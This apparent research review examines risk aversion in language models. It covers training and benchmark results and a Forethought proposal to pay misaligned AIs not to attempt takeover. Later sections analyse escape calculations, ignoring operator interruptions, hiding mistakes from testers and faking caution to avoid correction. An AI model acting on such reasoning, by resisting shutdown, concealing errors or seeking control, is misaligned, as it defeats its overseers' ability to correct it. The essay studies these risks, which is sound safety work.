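| Gemma-4-31B | 13.8% | 90.5% | 87.8% |

All four models could act cautiously when given a description telling them to, but only the Gemma models kept most of that caution without it. On four altered kinds of question, the best character-trained Qwen models chose correctly 90 and 95 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 57 percent for Qwen models trained on gambles. For the Gemma models, training on gambles worked as well as character training or better.

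Those four kinds of question mostly test for too little caution, so a model that avoided nearly every gamble would probably do well on them. In another set, the gambles were close to the point where a CARA agent would be indifferent. The larger Gemma model was too cautious on every one, and it answered without calculating. It seems to have learned a general tendency to play safe, but not the degree of risk aversion specified in its description.

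Caution transferred unevenly to other goods. The best version of Gemma-4-12B chose the CARA option about 85 percent of the time for its own money, 75 percent for hours of computing time, 57 percent for a user's money and 32 percent for lives saved. These differences aren't necessarily failures, because an agent can reasonably treat risks to its own money and to human lives differently. A user who prefers a higher average payoff may also not want the model to be cautious with their money.

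Some evidence suggests that the models learned more than a habit. Statements about character worked better on all four models than rules for particular situations, and adding worked examples usually made the results worse. But training Gemma-4-12B to imitate an unrelated character also raised its share of cautious choices at medium stakes from 18 to 34.5 percent, so part of the gain may have nothing to do with risk.

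### Cautious answers without a consistent rule

Models can also look cautious without any special training. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, asked 28 language models how much they would pay to play the St. Petersburg game. In this game, a fair coin is tossed until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if that happens on the first toss, and it doubles with each additional toss. Each possible toss adds $1 to the expected prize, which is therefore infinite, but people usually offer only a small amount to play.

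With ordinary random sampling, 26 of the models gave a finite bid, and the median was $10. The researchers then limited the game to 20 tosses. This removes the largest prizes, so no sensible player should pay more for the short game than for the full one. Yet 26 of the 28 models bid in line with the short game's expected value of $21, so the typical model offered about twice as much for a worse game. The models probably calculated the expected value when it was finite and gave a conventional small number when it wasn't.

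Asking the models to imagine being human left 73 of 112 response patterns unchanged. Huang and colleagues also compared models before and after instruction tuning, which trains them to follow requests. Bids fell in 25 of 48 comparisons, but response patterns became more human-like in only 10 of 42. The researchers judged human-likeness from earlier research and did not give people the same questions, so counts that rely on this judgment are less certain than the inconsistency between the two games.

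Training for good conduct can affect financial choices even if the training never mentions them. *AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025) reports the results of giving 50 models five tests of risk attitude, each repeated 100 times. In one test, a model can invest any part of $10 in an asset with a 67 percent chance of losing the money and a 33 percent chance of winning two and a half times the amount invested. Each dollar invested gains about 15 cents on average, so a risk-neutral agent should invest everything. Some models did, and others invested little or nothing.

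The researchers then trained five models to be more harmless, helpful and honest. A 10 percent increase in a model's ethics score reduced its appetite for risk by 2 to 8 percent, and the effect persisted when the researchers prompted the models to be bolder. Some of the trained models refused to invest at all. When the researchers had models forecast companies' investment from earnings calls, light training sometimes improved the forecasts, but heavy training made them too low.

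This is the best evidence here that caution can spread from one kind of training to a very different kind of choice. It doesn't settle whether the models acquired a preference, because a tendency to give careful-sounding answers would have similar effects. Ouyang and colleagues also found that each model's risk attitude was stable across tasks and stakes, which seems to conflict with the St. Petersburg results. But the tests differ, and a model that gives similar answers to many standard investment questions can still respond incoherently when the rules of a game change.

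### Paying a cautious AI not to rebel

Whether caution carries over to larger stakes matters for a proposal by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill in *Risk-Averse AIs* (Forethought, 2026). They worry that a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from what its developers intended, might try to seize control to gain far more resources for pursuing those goals. If the AI were risk-averse enough, it would prefer a likely modest payment to a less likely enormous gain, so developers could pay it to cooperate.

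Let q be the AI's estimate of its chance of a successful rebellion, and p its estimate of the chance that people will pay what they promised. If failure leaves it with nothing and success brings almost unlimited resources, a CARA agent prefers an offer of x dollars when

p(1 − e^(−αx)) > q

With α at 0.01, p at 0.51 and q at 0.50, an offer of $394 is enough. A risk-neutral AI with the same beliefs would demand about 98 percent of what it could gain by rebelling. Forethought calculates that $394 is equivalent to about 10 cents a day for an AI that discounts future income at 10 percent a year.

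The argument for paying an AI not to rebel depends on the AI wanting something that resources can buy, having sharply diminishing utility from resources, and thinking payment is more likely than a successful rebellion. If it thinks payment is no more likely, no offer is large enough, however cautious it is. It is then like a hungry bird that can't get the food it needs by foraging safely. Forethought accepts that extremely powerful AIs might be in this position, and hopes that developers could first pay less powerful ones to help with safety research and reveal any misalignment.

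More caution isn't always better. Suppose an AI can either cooperate for a 51 percent chance of $394 or steal $10 with a 99 percent chance of success. It would cooperate if its risk aversion α were 0.01, but steal if α were 0.1. An AI with α at one millionth would cooperate for about $3.94 million, which Forethought considers affordable for a very capable worker. But that AI would value an even chance of $100 within about a tenth of a cent of the gamble's $50 average payout, so training gambles of the size that Zhang and colleagues used could not be used to distinguish it from a risk-neutral AI.

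The proposal concerns money, computing power and other real resources, but *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses methods that make a model risk-averse about its training reward, usually by improving its worst results. A model could avoid very low scores and still gamble freely with money. Selection for surviving every round also acts on scores, so it gives little direct reason to expect the caution about real resources that the proposal needs.

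Forethought also warns against paying AIs in points that developers control, because an AI could be cautious about points and still aim to maximise paperclips. It recommends real payments during training, partly because capable AIs may recognise fake ones. The questions in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark use imaginary money, so they test a model's stated choices.

An AI that depends on its developer for income might lose it through a change of policy or management. If the chance of this is 1 percent a year, the chance that it happens within a century is 63 percent, so an AI that cared mainly about the distant future might prefer a single escape attempt with a 30 percent chance of failure. An AI with α at 0.01 has little reason to make that attempt, because it gains almost nothing from money beyond the next few hundred dollars. At $10 a day it would earn $400 in 40 days, during which the risk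 of losing its income is only about 0.1 percent. This argument works only if the AI's caution applies to resources it can use soon, and not to an outcome a century away.

An AI averse to terrible outcomes may also take drastic steps to prevent them. Forethought gives the example of an AI that cares only about human welfare and might try to drive humanity extinct to guard against a small risk of an even worse fate. It therefore advises against combining this kind of risk aversion with a goal of maximising welfare without constraints.

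Many valuable projects are risky, so an AI that is cautious about everything might be less useful. Forethought argues that an AI can be cautious about its own income without being cautious about its employer's, just as a bonus can encourage a risk-averse fund manager to take good risks with clients' money. Two experiments give some reason to doubt that training will keep these attitudes separate. Dhoot and colleagues found that caution spread to a user's money, and Ouyang and colleagues found that heavily trained models made forecasts that were too low. However, neither experiment paid models in a way that rewarded useful risk-taking, so neither tests Forethought's solution.

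Payment also depends on someone being able to judge the work. For alignment research, where a plan may look sound and still fail, Forethought suggests paying a bonus years later, when people can evaluate the plan. An AI that doubts it will receive the bonus may still submit whatever pleases its current reviewers.

Developers can't safely train an AI on real opportunities to take over the world, so they must rely on caution learned from small gambles. An AI that already wanted vast resources might also choose cautiously in training only to avoid correction. Forethought argues that risk aversion should be easier to instil than most goals, because the trainer can calculate the right answer and many degrees of caution would be enough. It cites an experiment in which 32 examples were enough to make GPT-4o choose cautiously. But learning quickly doesn't guarantee reliable generalisation, and the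 strongest direct evidence on generalisation is still the roughly 70 percent rate of cooperation at astronomical stakes.

Some critics think a risk-neutral AI could be safer in one respect, because it might attempt a takeover early, fail, and alert people to the danger, while a cautious AI might wait until it was nearly sure of success. But an AI would need a real chance of success to try, so relying on this warning could be very dangerous. Paying AIs could provide a safer warning if a misaligned AI spent its money on its own goals despite instructions to give it away, though people might find that less convincing than a failed takeover.

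### Self-preservation and hidden mistakes

Training against failure could also make an agent less safe, because a policy selected for never failing might learn to resist interruption or conceal its mistakes. Whether selection favours these behaviours depends on what counts as failure.

Suppose an operator interrupts an agent in 5 percent of rounds, and an unfinished task counts as a failure. An agent that always stops when told survives all 20 rounds 36 percent of the time, while one that ignores the operator and finishes its work always survives. Selection for average performance also favours the agent that ignores the operator, but by less, since it passes 100 percent of rounds and the obedient agent passes 95 percent. If the tester instead fails any agent that ignores an interruption and passes any that stops, the obedient agent always survives and the other survives 36 percent of the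 time.

An agent that ignores interruptions may have learned only to finish tasks, not to value its own survival. Researchers could test this by trying to shut it down between tasks, when it has nothing left to finish. Resistance then would be better evidence of self-preservation, but it would not show that selection for surviving every round was the cause. Forethought points out that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to survive, so training on average performance could produce the same behaviour. To identify the cause, researchers would need to compare agents trained in both ways.

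Dhoot and colleagues gave four models questionnaires before and after character training. Answers that favoured self-preservation became more common in some models and less common in others, while answers that favoured seeking power changed only modestly. The preference for immediate rewards increased in all four models. These results count against a simple rule that caution about money always brings a stronger wish to survive, but they provide only limited, indirect evidence about agents selected for surviving every round.

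The claim that selection favours hiding failures also rests on argument here. Suppose two agents each make a mistake in 5 percent of rounds. One reports every mistake and fails the round, while the other hides its mistakes and the tester catches half of them. Their average success rates are close, at 95 and 97.5 percent, but the honest agent survives all 100 rounds of a series 0.6 percent of the time and the dishonest one 8 percent, so a long series strongly favours concealment.

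An agent could mislead the customer and still pass most of Li and colleagues' business tasks, so these tests leave room for dishonesty. This doesn't show that training on such tests makes agents dishonest.

A tester can change the incentive by excusing some of the mistakes an agent reports. Concealment succeeds half the time in this example, so an agent is more likely to survive by reporting its mistakes once the tester excuses more than half of them. Excusing all of them would make honesty safest but would also remove the pressure to avoid mistakes.
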